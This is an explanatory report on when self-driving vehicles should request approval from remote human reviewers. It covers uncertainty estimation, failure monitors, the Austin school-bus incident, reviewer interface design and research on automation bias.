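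Engineers can test a fixed rule exhaustively, and an auditor can read it. It also works when the planner assigns a path high confidence, since crossing a solid line triggers the request regardless of the score. But the rule is coarse, because crossing the line on an empty road with a clear view may be safer than many legal manoeuvres that no reviewer sees.

Rules can also check a learned planner's output directly, as in SafetyNet and InterFuser, two systems that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) cites. Sometimes the check makes a request for approval unnecessary. *DriveSafer* (2026) compares DiffusionDrive, a learned planner, with a new planner that consults the road map and generates an alternative when its first path leaves the road. On the NAVSIM benchmark, DiffusionDrive's path left the drivable area in 448 cases, and the new planner's did in 154.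 The new planner's training also penalised unsafe paths, so the map check doesn't account for the whole improvement. Even so, a vehicle that can repair such a path by itself shouldn't ask a reviewer to assess it.

### Disagreement and unfamiliar scenes

For everything the rules don't cover, the ADS needs to estimate its own reliability. One common signal is disagreement. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) measures how far a planner's candidate paths differ at one moment and how much they change from one moment to the next, and combines the two into a score from 0 to 1. The system asks a human for help when the score passes a threshold.

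Disagreement is an imperfect guide to *p*. If a planner can pass a traffic cone on either side, its candidate paths will differ widely even though both are fine. The networks can also agree on a bad path when their training recordings share the same gaps. Measured gains so far are modest. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a simple driving rule based on this kind of spread raised the driving score by 1.7% in simulation.

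Research on robots shows why a test for disagreement between models should be paired with a test for risk. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains robots to call a human to take over in two situations. The first is an unfamiliar state, detected by training several copies of the control software on different samples of the data and measuring how far their actions diverge. The second is a risky state, where a separate network predicts that the robot will probably fail. A robot may have seen a tight spot many times and still be likely to get stuck there, so a test for unfamiliarity would miss the risk.

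The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. With human help available, the full system succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, compared with 12 of 20 without the unfamiliarity signal and 18 of 20 without the risk signal. The difference between 20 and 18 is too small to mean much by itself. But after training, with no human available, the full system succeeded in 73 of 100 runs, while each version missing one signal succeeded in 49 of 100.

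Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human watches all three robots and decides when to step in | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger, an earlier method in which the robot asks | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger, a later version of it | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
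| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants did better if the robots decided when to ask for help than if participants had to watch them constantly, as long as the robots chose well. SafeDAgger interrupted participants almost three times as often as ThriftyDAgger and completed a third as many tasks. The comparison applies only partly to robotaxis, because participants steered the robots themselves and dropping a ring could not injure anyone.

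ThriftyDAgger lets the user choose a target request rate, such as 1% of steps, and sets each signal's threshold at the top 1% of its past values. This keeps the workload predictable, but the target rate isn't based on the cost rules above. If a software update makes the planner worse, reviewers still get the same number of requests, and more bad paths get through.

### Warnings from driving planners

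*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tests similar signals on end-to-end driving planners, which use one large trained network to turn camera images into a path. It compares several warning systems and reports their AUROC, which is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1.

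On a network that draws a map of the lanes, the best unfamiliarity detector scored 0.729. A system trained on past failures scored 0.780 when it used the network's internal signals and 0.825 when it used only the finished lane map. Internal signals also gave the lower score for VAD, an end-to-end planner. A warning system that used them scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal signals to the second system did not measurably improve its score.

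A remote centre may therefore be able to estimate *p* from data the vehicle already sends. But the method is less reliable than the scores suggest. In the lane-map test, discarding the 40% of frames with the worst warning scores still left failures in about 23% of the rest. A failure there meant lane lines that were more than half a metre out on average. For VAD's 0.924, it meant a path that averaged more than two metres from the human driver's, though such a path can still be safe. Advani and colleagues repeated the VAD comparison with failures such as touching the road boundary, and the internal signals still added nothing measurable.

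In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to predict more serious failures: collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and leaving the route. They recorded three planners on 220 simulated routes and trained a small add-on to recognise the two seconds before a failure. On the planner DriveTransformer, the add-on scored 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a method that monitors plans for instability.

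With the threshold set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of ordinary frames, the add-on warned of 49.7% of the failures and the rival method warned of 50.5%. The add-on therefore detected no more failures at that setting, despite its better overall score. Liang and colleagues chose this threshold on the test routes themselves, which probably makes both methods look better than they are.

Such alarms come too late and too often for an approval gate. The average warning time was 0.7 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, which implies about 1.4 seconds for detected failures. No reviewer can judge a path in that time. The simulator runs at 20 frames per second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false-alarm frame per second, although these frames probably come in clusters. These alarms are better suited to slowing the vehicle down, and it can request help once it has stopped.

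A weak warning can still be useful if the vehicle has time to wait. Suppose a detector flags half of all bad proposals and 5% of acceptable ones. A flag then multiplies the odds that a proposal is bad by ten, and the absence of a flag roughly halves them. If 1 proposal in 100,000 is bad, a flag raises *p* to 1 in 10,000, which is above the break-even of 1 in 36,000, while no flag lowers it to 1 in 190,000. The vehicle should therefore ask for approval when a proposal is flagged and otherwise go. But if 1 proposal in 10,000 is bad, even an unflagged one has a *p* of about 1 in 19,000, so the vehicle should ask every time, regardless of the detector's output.

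### Calibration and conformal prediction

That arithmetic works only if the estimates of *p* are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the proposals the ADS gives a 1% chance of being unacceptable really are unacceptable. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested networks that forecast how pedestrians will move and found that planners succeeded more often when the forecasts' stated confidence was close to correct, but that a smaller average error did not necessarily help.

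Checking calibration near the break-even takes a lot of data. If a company sees no bad path in *n* proposals, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad paths is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate for a class of proposals is below 1 in 36,000 would therefore take about 108,000 proposals without a bad one. A company might gather that many for pulling out around parked vans, but never for unusual scenes, where it most needs an estimate.

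Conformal prediction avoids the need for calibrated confidence by correcting the planner's scores against a set of solved examples. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, in which a language model plans a robot's next step. The method works as follows:

1. Collect *N* example scenes and label the correct option in each.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct option.
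3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new scene, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

Suppose a vehicle has 99 examples and a target failure rate of 10%. It uses the 90th-lowest score, which might be 0.7, and keeps every path with a share of at least 30%. If the shares are 94%, 5% and 1%, only one path remains and the vehicle proceeds, but if they are 55%, 40% and 5%, two remain and it waits for approval. The correct path will be among those kept at least 90% of the time, even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

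Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. The instructions included putting "the bowl" in the microwave when one of two bowls was metal. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of raw confidence until the total passes a limit, and they tuned that limit to match KnowNo's planning success.

| | KnowNo | Simpler method | No help |
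|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct plan | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Completed the task | 76% | 75% | 51% |
| Asked for help | 67% | 81% | 0% |

KnowNo does reduce requests for help, but a robot that asks in two cases out of three still depends heavily on people. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. Worse confidence scores led to more questions instead of more mistakes, as they should.

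The guarantee is much weaker on the road than it sounds. It is an average over all scenes, so the method could fail at every open trench and still meet its target. With N labelled examples, the lowest failure rate it can guarantee is 1 in (N + 1). Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, so they could not guarantee a rate below about 1 in 400. A target of 1 in 36,000 would need about 36,000 labelled scenes, and with fewer the method would keep every option and always ask the human.

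The guarantee also depends on new scenes resembling the calibration examples. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies the method to driving paths. There, the guarantee requires the same path-selection procedure on the road as during calibration, and drive sessions that are statistically interchangeable. A planner update breaks the first condition, and a move to a new city may break the second. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for robot arms, where the guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions.

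Calibrating an alarm on failures takes far fewer examples than calibrating it on ordinary scenes. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that must not spill a bottle. The robot switches to a backup controller when the predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold set from recorded spills. With 99 recorded failures, a designer could aim to miss no more than 1% of similar ones. This doesn't limit false alarms, so the remote human's workload could still be enormous.

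KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which matters more for a self-driving vehicle than for a kitchen robot. If the robot asks for help in 67% of cases and the person is wrong in 10% of those, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%. Ren and colleagues list human error as a limitation and suggest accounting for it in the method.

### When the reviewer is unlikely to know either

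Asking a reviewer helps if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the planner, which the planner's doubt alone doesn't show. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) uses this distinction to separate two families of methods. In selective prediction, a model withholds its answer when it is unreliable and may pass the case to an expert. Learning to defer trains the system to choose the handoffs that give the best overall result, which requires estimating how the expert would do on the same case.

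Consider two scenes with made-up numbers. In the first, there is dense fog and 5% of the planner's paths are unacceptable, but the reviewer sees the same grey images and catches only 10% of those paths. In the second, a strange object, a deflated bouncy castle, lies in the road. Only 1% of the planner's paths are unacceptable, and the reviewer catches 90% of those because they recognise the object.

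| | Fog | Strange object |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad path, *p* | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate, *r* | 10% | 90% |
| Bad paths prevented if the vehicle would go ahead | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Bad paths added if it would stay stopped | 4.5% | 0.1% |

A remote reviewer prevents nearly twice as many bad manoeuvres by checking the request about the object as by checking the one made in fog. The difference is far greater for a stopped vehicle, because a request made in fog adds 45 times as much risk. Ranking requests by the planner's uncertainty would send the fog request first, but that vehicle should wait for the fog to clear or for field staff to arrive.

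To estimate this difference, a company needs reviewers' answers across many types of scene, including some the vehicle could have handled alone, and a reliable judgement of which answers were right. A catch rate averaged over all requests would hide the difference. The estimates also go out of date when the staff, the cameras or the display change.

The answer must also be able to change the plan. If the vehicle would take the same path whatever an unknown object on the pavement turns out to be, asking about it is wasted effort. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) uses simulation to estimate the expected planning gain, which is how much better the plan would be if the doubt were resolved. Its method calls for help only when the gain is large enough and the answer can arrive in time. The helper in the experiments is a cloud computing service, but the test suits human reviewers equally well.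 In simulation, the method reduced unnecessary calls and increased the share of successful drives. So far it handles uncertainty about obstacles that stand still or move little, and the paper leaves the intentions of other road users to future work.

### When the planner is confidently wrong

All these signals fail if the planner chooses a bad path without any sign of uncertainty, and there is evidence that this is common. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined DiffusionDrive's collisions in simulated scenes where another road user gets in the way. In 95.9% of them, the planner's own perception had detected the other road user before the crash, but the planner still chose a bad path. The figure for a second planner, SparseDrive, was 95.8%.

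These scenes are deliberately hostile, so the collision rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The finding still matters for choosing a trigger, because a gate that opens a request only when perception is unsure of an object would probably not have opened one in most of these crashes. The opposite fault also occurs. *SUPER-AD* (2025) points out that end-to-end planners may have no mechanism for recognising when perception is uncertain, so the uncertainty never affects their choice of path.

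Fixed rules give some protection because they don't depend on the planner's confidence. A separate collision check on the planned path would help with obstacles the vehicle has detected. To find the remaining errors, a company has to examine a random sample of the manoeuvres that triggered nothing. Otherwise its estimate of *p* comes only from cases the ADS had already flagged.

### Asking when the vehicle could proceed

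Waymo's ADS may ask a remote agent for input even when it could confidently proceed, which Waymo described in its letter to Senator Markey as "a helpful safety redundancy." These requests take little more than the agent's time. They provide some protection, but less than requiring the vehicle to wait for approval, because the agent's answer may arrive after the vehicle has acted.

The first cost rule still works if the catch rate is multiplied by the share of answers that arrive in time. Suppose the agent's time costs 20 cents, the catch rate is 0.8 and one answer in five arrives before the vehicle resolves the question itself. With L = $50,000 and no cost for mistaken refusals, the break-even is 0.20 / (0.16 × 50,000), or 1 in 40,000. That is close to the figure for a full gate, so Waymo's policy is reasonable on these numbers. The policy may do better than this estimate, because the questions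 the ADS resolves quickly are probably the easy ones, and most of the late answers are to those questions.

Each answer also gives Waymo a human judgement to compare with what the ADS decided alone, which is the sort of data that calibration and learning to defer require. The practice can catch some confident mistakes too, but only when the ADS has recognised that the situation is ambiguous.

The main argument against optional requests is that they take up the same agents as urgent ones. A policy that takes little of their time on a normal day can overload the centre when many vehicles meet the same problem, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo should therefore rank optional requests below those from stopped vehicles, cancel them once the ADS has decided, and suspend them when the queue grows. Waymo says that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced" requests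 per mile, but gives no figures. Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's plan, which would show whether the second opinions are worth having, but Waymo withheld the figure as confidential.

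## What the reviewer is shown, and what happens when the answer is wrong

How often a reviewer catches a bad path depends partly on what the reviewer can see. Even a careful reviewer will approve a path across an open trench if the trench isn't visible in the picture. A badly worded question can also lead a reviewer who has understood the scene correctly to give the vehicle the wrong instruction.

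### Live video, replays and maps

Live video shows the street as it was a fraction of a second ago, which suits questions about whether a gap is clear. A short replay can show what happened before the reviewer connected, such as a worker waving the vehicle through. Replays also help with flashing lights, since a lamp lit for a tenth of each cycle looks dark in about nine out of ten still pictures. The reviewer may mistake a replay for live video, so the display should label replays and return to the live view before accepting an answer.

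A map or bird's-eye view makes distances and lane boundaries easier to judge, but the software draws much of it from the vehicle's own detections. If the perception software mistook the trench for dark asphalt, the map will show smooth road there, while the reviewer might notice the mistake in the camera picture. A reviewer with only a map would miss many of the errors that people are best able to find.

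*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites tests over mobile and Wi-Fi networks in which higher-resolution images took longer to arrive. Since network delay matters little in path approval, a centre should usually accept another tenth of a second of delay for a sharper picture. Sound can help too, and Zoox's letter to Senator Markey describes a tool that gives tacticians access to audio from the ADS.

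### Waymo's design for recommending a path

*User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application from Waymo, describes a complete review screen. The application doesn't show that Waymo built the screen or that its agents use it, but it is one of the few detailed public designs.

In the main example, a car has broken down in the middle of an intersection, across the robotaxi's route. The reviewer sees a nearly live camera picture with two possible paths drawn on it.

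| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Around the stranded car and back to the original route | Down a different street |
| Vehicle's confidence | 94% | 98% |
| Travel time shown | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |

The screen can also show a road map, the reason the vehicle reports for being stuck, how long it has waited, and the predicted movements of other road users. In the example, the robotaxi may have requested help because it wrongly predicted that the stranded car would drive off. The reviewer can suppress that prediction, and the software then generates new paths. This is the best part of the design, because it lets the reviewer correct the mistaken prediction rather than only choose among paths based on it.

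After the reviewer selects a path, the computer can simulate the manoeuvre and send the instruction only if the result passes a success threshold. The simulation should catch a path that is too tight for the vehicle, but it is less useful when the simulated street contains the same error as the vehicle's model of the real street.

The confidence figures are harder to defend. If they are calibrated, path A fails three times as often as path B (6% against 2%), though both figures look reassuring. Both failure rates are also far above the illustrative break-even of 1 in 36,000 calculated earlier, although many of these failures might only leave the vehicle stuck. Winter and Nihalani link the confidence level to the manoeuvres a path requires but do not define failure. A statement such as "6 in 100 similar attempts got stuck" would be more useful to a reviewer.

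The computer can also colour the paths by confidence and remove those below a threshold before the reviewer sees them. A shorter list is quicker to read, but a good path may have scored badly because the planner misread the scene, which is often why the vehicle requested help. The reviewer should therefore be able to restore the removed paths. The computer can also recommend a path that worked for earlier vehicles or human drivers at the same place, which the reviewer can approve, reject or modify. Past success is useful evidence that the path gets around a fixed obstacle, but much weaker evidence that it suits current traffic.

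Winter and Nihalani present speed as a main benefit. The vehicle might get its answer before it stops, and each operator might help more vehicles. They report no test of whether reviewers refuse more bad paths with this screen than without it. Given the experimental evidence on automation bias, a highlighted recommendation could even lead reviewers to refuse fewer. Showing the scene for a few seconds before revealing the recommended path would be an easy precaution.

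### What user studies measured

Colley and colleagues compared three interfaces in a simulation of motorway roadworks with 23 participants. In path planning, the participant chose one of several paths that the system offered. In waypoint guidance, they clicked a series of points, and in trajectory guidance they dragged the mouse along the route. Between one and four vehicles asked for help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each participant completed all 12 combinations of interface and number of vehicles, handling 30 requests in total.

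Participants clearly preferred path planning. It scored highest for usability, though lower for satisfaction, and participants resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. The task explains part of this result. Each vehicle had to cover 600 metres, but the display initially showed only the next 200. Without zooming out, participants using trajectory guidance had to draw at least ten paths per vehicle with the mouse, compared with seven inputs for waypoint guidance and three for path planning. With four vehicles waiting, they had 3 seconds for each drawn path or 10 seconds for each path-planning choice. Ready-made paths may have a smaller advantage on a city street, where one short path often solves the problem.

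Designers also can't use the study to determine which interface is safest. Its research questions covered usability, acceptance, performance and efficiency, and a person who approves everything immediately could do well on most of those. The simulated vehicle avoided collisions by itself but didn't check beforehand whether a path led out of the roadworks, and the simulation had no network delay.

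Colley and colleagues also summarise earlier work on what the display should contain:

- Brecht and colleagues had eight industry experts assess six ways of helping a vehicle. They recommended combining shared control, collaborative planning and perception modification, in which the person corrects what the vehicle believes about the scene.
- In the Swedish HAVOC project, 15 participants monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events. They wanted a view all around the truck and were unsure when it could take over again.
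- Kettwich and colleagues tested a public-transport workstation with six monitors and a touchscreen. The overall design seemed suitable, but some of the suggested improvements concerned an overwhelming amount of information.
- Tener and Lanir studied remote driving and concluded that the display should emphasise why the vehicle needs help, describe the road and suggest actions.

Together, these studies support a main screen that shows the reason for the call and a full view of the surroundings, with everything else available on request. They rely heavily on the opinions of small groups, which are useful for finding missing information but a poor basis for estimating how often a reviewer will be wrong.

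### The Austin school bus

The best-documented wrong answer appears in the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals on to stop and stay stopped. The road had two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the sky was clear.

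An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for the school bus. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car, traveling in the same direction as the Waymo vehicle, then passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same. There were no crashes.

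The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't include the picture the agent saw, how long the agent took or what other answers the agent could have chosen, so it doesn't establish why the agent was wrong. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final findings in early 2027.

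On the published facts, neither the lack of a U.S. driving licence nor an outdated picture from a slow connection looks likely to explain the agent's wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks about both. The staff it criticises for holding only foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay from its U.S. centres is far too short to hide signals that were still active when the vehicle left. To hide them, the picture would have had to be frozen or several seconds old.

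Other explanations are possible. The strobes may have looked dark in the frames the agent saw, or the agent may have seen cars driving past and assumed the signals were off. The agent may also have looked at the wrong vehicle or pressed the wrong button. Each would need a different remedy, so a designer should not treat the case as proof that the agent was careless.

The incident followed an earlier software fault. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the U.S. vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo vehicles stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo corrected the software on 3,067 vehicles. In the January case the vehicle did wait, but it left after a human gave the wrong answer. Even if a vehicle is made more cautious, the same error can therefore still occur at the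 remote centre.

The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether the correction worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Their causes are still under investigation, and remote staff may not have been responsible for all of them. Waymo said it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

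A single case also can't provide an error rate. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's vehicles safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, but Waymo has not published how many of those involve a question to an agent or how often the agents answer correctly.

### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The question in Austin combined whether the object was a school bus with whether its signals were active. A "no" could therefore mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals weren't active, or both.

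| What the reviewer believes | Likely answer | What the vehicle should do |
|---|---|---|
| It is a school bus and its signals are on | Yes | Stay stopped |
| It is a school bus and its signals are off | No | Pass carefully, watching for children |
| It is some other vehicle | No | Treat it as ordinary traffic |
| It is a school bus but the signals are hard to see | Unclear | Stay stopped |

Separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arm would remove much of this ambiguity and give the ADS more answers to compare with its own detections. If its cameras have tracked a large yellow bus for ten seconds and the reviewer answers that it is a delivery van, either the reviewer or the ADS is probably assessing the wrong object.

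Open questions such as "What is happening here?" let the reviewer mention something the engineers did not foresee. But turning a free description into an instruction takes more time and adds another chance of error. A reasonable compromise is to offer a short list of specific answers and a way to report that none of them fits.

The list of answers should include "I cannot tell". Without it, a reviewer with a blurred picture has to guess, and the vehicle treats the guess as fact. Choosing that answer should have a safe result, such as the vehicle staying stopped while the system requests a better view or a second opinion. None of the seven companies' letters describes an "I cannot tell" button, although Waymo's letter says operators must escalate if the connection becomes very slow.

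Performance targets can discourage agents from using the "I cannot tell" button. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time needed to connect and resolve a request. An agent who admits uncertainty will look slower on both companies' timing measures. However, Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake until the agent has retrained, which gives agents a reason to admit uncertainty rather than guess. A centre should check that "I cannot tell" doesn't count against agents who use it.

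A countdown on the screen can pressure the reviewer to answer before looking properly. When the time runs out, the system should send the request to someone else and never accept whichever answer was highlighted.

### Why the vehicle can accept a wrong answer

Markey's staff say all seven companies made the promise to ignore dangerous advice, but Tesla's published letter does not explicitly include it. The letter makes the narrower promise of a "carefully validated safety envelope" that restricts speed and checks the connection.

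The industry's case is strongest for suggested paths. Waymo says in its letter that the ADS keeps validating suggestions as it drives and responds if the surroundings change. It also says it checks that the system works as designed in every software release. Motional reports no crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part.

In Austin, however, the path was physically clear and other cars had just used it, so a check for obstacles would probably have approved it. The manoeuvre was unacceptable because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was the question the vehicle had sent to the agent.

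The objection from Senator Edward J. Markey's office is therefore sound where a company relies on the ADS to correct errors in factual answers. The incident doesn't show that the obstacle check fails, because there was no obstacle to detect. Waymo could test the weakness by giving the ADS deliberately wrong answers in simulation before each release. In its letter, Waymo mentions validating the system but doesn't specify whether the tests include such answers.

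In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman lists decisions that reviewers might make, such as reading a traffic signal, interpreting a hand gesture, or judging whether a shape is a person. He argues more broadly that the important test is whether a wrong decision can hurt someone, not whether the reviewer has a steering wheel. He also cites a second Waymo case in which a vehicle acted on a person's wrong answer about a signal. In January 2024, a robotaxi went through a red light after an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the robotaxi, though there were no reports of injuries.

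The ADS could resist some wrong answers if it treated them as evidence and not as settled facts. Suppose *m* is the chance that a reviewer answers "No" when the signals are active, and *f* is the chance of answering "Yes" when they are off. After a "No":

odds that the signals are active = previous odds × m / (1 − f)

With both error rates at 2%, each "No" divides the odds by 49. The table shows what this means for three starting estimates.

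| Vehicle's estimate that the signals are active | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |

If the vehicle was already 90% sure that the signals were on, one "No" from a good reviewer still leaves a 16% chance that children are boarding, and the vehicle should stay put. If it discards its own estimate when the answer arrives, it loses that protection. The calculation needs calibrated estimates, which are hard to obtain for rare scenes. Giving the detection too much weight is also a mistake, because it would leave a vehicle stuck at the smoking manhole. The required certainty should therefore rise with the harm a wrong answer could cause.

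### Staying stopped when the answers conflict

For a school bus, waiting is usually the best response to doubt, since the bus will withdraw its stop arms and leave. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the signals are active, the reviewer is right 98% of the time, an unacceptable manoeuvre loses $50,000 and asking costs $1. Under the earlier rule for a stopped vehicle, asking is then worthwhile only if staying stopped would cost more than about $1,000. A minute's delay to an empty robotaxi costs far less. The vehicle should wait first and ask only if the scene hasn't changed after a few minutes, for instance because the bus has broken down.

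The same default should apply when the reviewer's answer contradicts a strong detection. The system can show the reviewer what conflicts with their answer, such as a picture of the object the vehicle classified as a stop arm, and ask again. If the reviewer still disagrees with the detection, the request should go to another person.

Stopping can be dangerous on a railway crossing or a fast road, where the vehicle may need to move a short distance to safety. But moving is sometimes more dangerous. Koopman describes a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco that sent a crash alert to the remote centre, then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, with a pedestrian trapped underneath. Such cases are an important exception to the earlier argument for letting vehicles pull over after a collision without approval. If a person may be under or against the vehicle, it should not move until someone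 has established where that person is.

An approval step alone might not have helped. Koopman imagines a remote operator who tells the Cruise vehicle to pull over and misses the signs that it is dragging someone. The display would need to show the area around the wheels and the seconds before the impact, and if the operator answered "I cannot tell", the vehicle would have to stay still until someone arrived.

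### A second reviewer

None of the seven letters describes a mandatory second reviewer. Motional's agents can escalate to on-site supervisors, and supervisors at Waymo and Zoox provide support in real time. But these arrangements help mainly when the agent or a supervisor notices a problem, and an agent who is confidently wrong won't ask for help. For a few high-stakes questions, the software should automatically require an answer from a second reviewer. These could include questions about school-bus signals, traffic lights, whether an object is a person, and whether to move after a collision.

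The second reviewer should not see the first answer, and the vehicle should proceed only if both say it is safe. If each misses active signals 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss them in 1 case in 2,500. In practice, though, they look at the same pictures. If half of the mistakes came from pictures that would mislead anyone, both reviewers would be wrong in about 1 case in 100, so the second reviewer would only halve the error rate. Giving them different evidence, such as live video for one and a replay from another camera for the other, would make the second opinion more valuable.

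The extra work is manageable if the list is short. If 2% of requests need a second answer, the centre handles 2% more answers, although each of those vehicles must wait for the slower reviewer. Someone with a wider role could also do these second reviews. Colley and colleagues describe a proposal by Schrank and Kettwich for a remote coordinator who monitors all incidents and how staff handle them.

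### Marking the evidence and limiting the approval

A centre can also require the reviewer to mark what supports the answer. For a school bus, the reviewer might click on the folded stop arm and the unlit lamps before answering that the signals are off. A reviewer who can't find them should answer "I cannot tell". The ADS can compare the position of the marks with the object it asked about. The marks also help investigators tell whether the reviewer misread the picture or misclicked.

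Marking takes time, and tired staff may learn to click without looking. It also works less well for confirming that something is absent, such as a pedestrian, because there is nothing to mark. To confirm that a gap is clear, the reviewer could instead mark each area they checked. The interface studies described here did not compare answers with and without marking, so a company should test marking before relying on it.

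Factual answers need an expiry time, as approved paths do, because a reviewer might correctly answer that a bus's signals are off one second before the driver switches them on. An approval should also end early if the vehicle detects a relevant change, such as a new flashing light or a door opening. Each approval should cover only the manoeuvre the reviewer saw, so that permission to pass one bus doesn't apply to the next. Expiry would not have prevented the error in Austin, where the answer was wrong from the start.

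## Evidence that people approve machine proposals too readily

Marking evidence and limiting approvals help only if the reviewer examines the proposal. Psychologists have described four reasons why a person checking a machine may let an error through. The examples in the table are invented.

| Effect | What happens | Example at a remote centre |
|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | A person checks a machine less than its error rate warrants, because it is usually right | The reviewer glances at one camera and approves |
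| Automation bias | A person follows the machine's suggestion in place of their own reading of the evidence | The reviewer sees cones across the lane but assumes the planner has allowed for them |
| Loss of vigilance | A person notices less the longer they watch | Someone watching a wall of camera feeds misses a stalled vehicle in the second hour |
| Low-prevalence effect | A person misses something more often because it is rare | After hundreds of good paths, the reviewer overlooks one that crosses a trench |

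People often call all four "complacency", but they need different remedies. Shorter shifts may help someone who has watched screens for two hours, but they do little for a reviewer who sees the recommended path before looking at the street. The NTSB has not determined why the agent in Austin gave the wrong answer about the school bus, so that case isn't evidence for any of the four.

### Complacency when people have other work

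*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. In it, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed.

Some participants used a system whose reliability stayed constant, either high or low. Others used one whose reliability switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants using a constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. A plausible reason is that people see little need to keep checking a machine that always performs the same way.

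When monitoring was their only task, however, the participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

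This is encouraging for remote centres that give each reviewer one request at a time, because those reviewers resemble the participants who had a single task and checked well. A centre loses this advantage if its reviewers must also reassure passengers, write up the previous request or monitor other vehicles. The comparison is also imperfect, because the participants were looking for malfunctions that the machine had failed to report, whereas a reviewer receives a specific proposal that may be wrong.

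### Automation bias when the machine suggests an answer

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link missing advice to complacency and incorrect advice to automation bias. They also study how people respond when a decision aid first fails after a long run of correct advice. A bad path sent for approval is incorrect advice, so automation bias threatens an approval gate more directly than complacency does.

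In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it did worse at monitoring than people who didn't. They missed events that it did not flag, and they followed wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted them.

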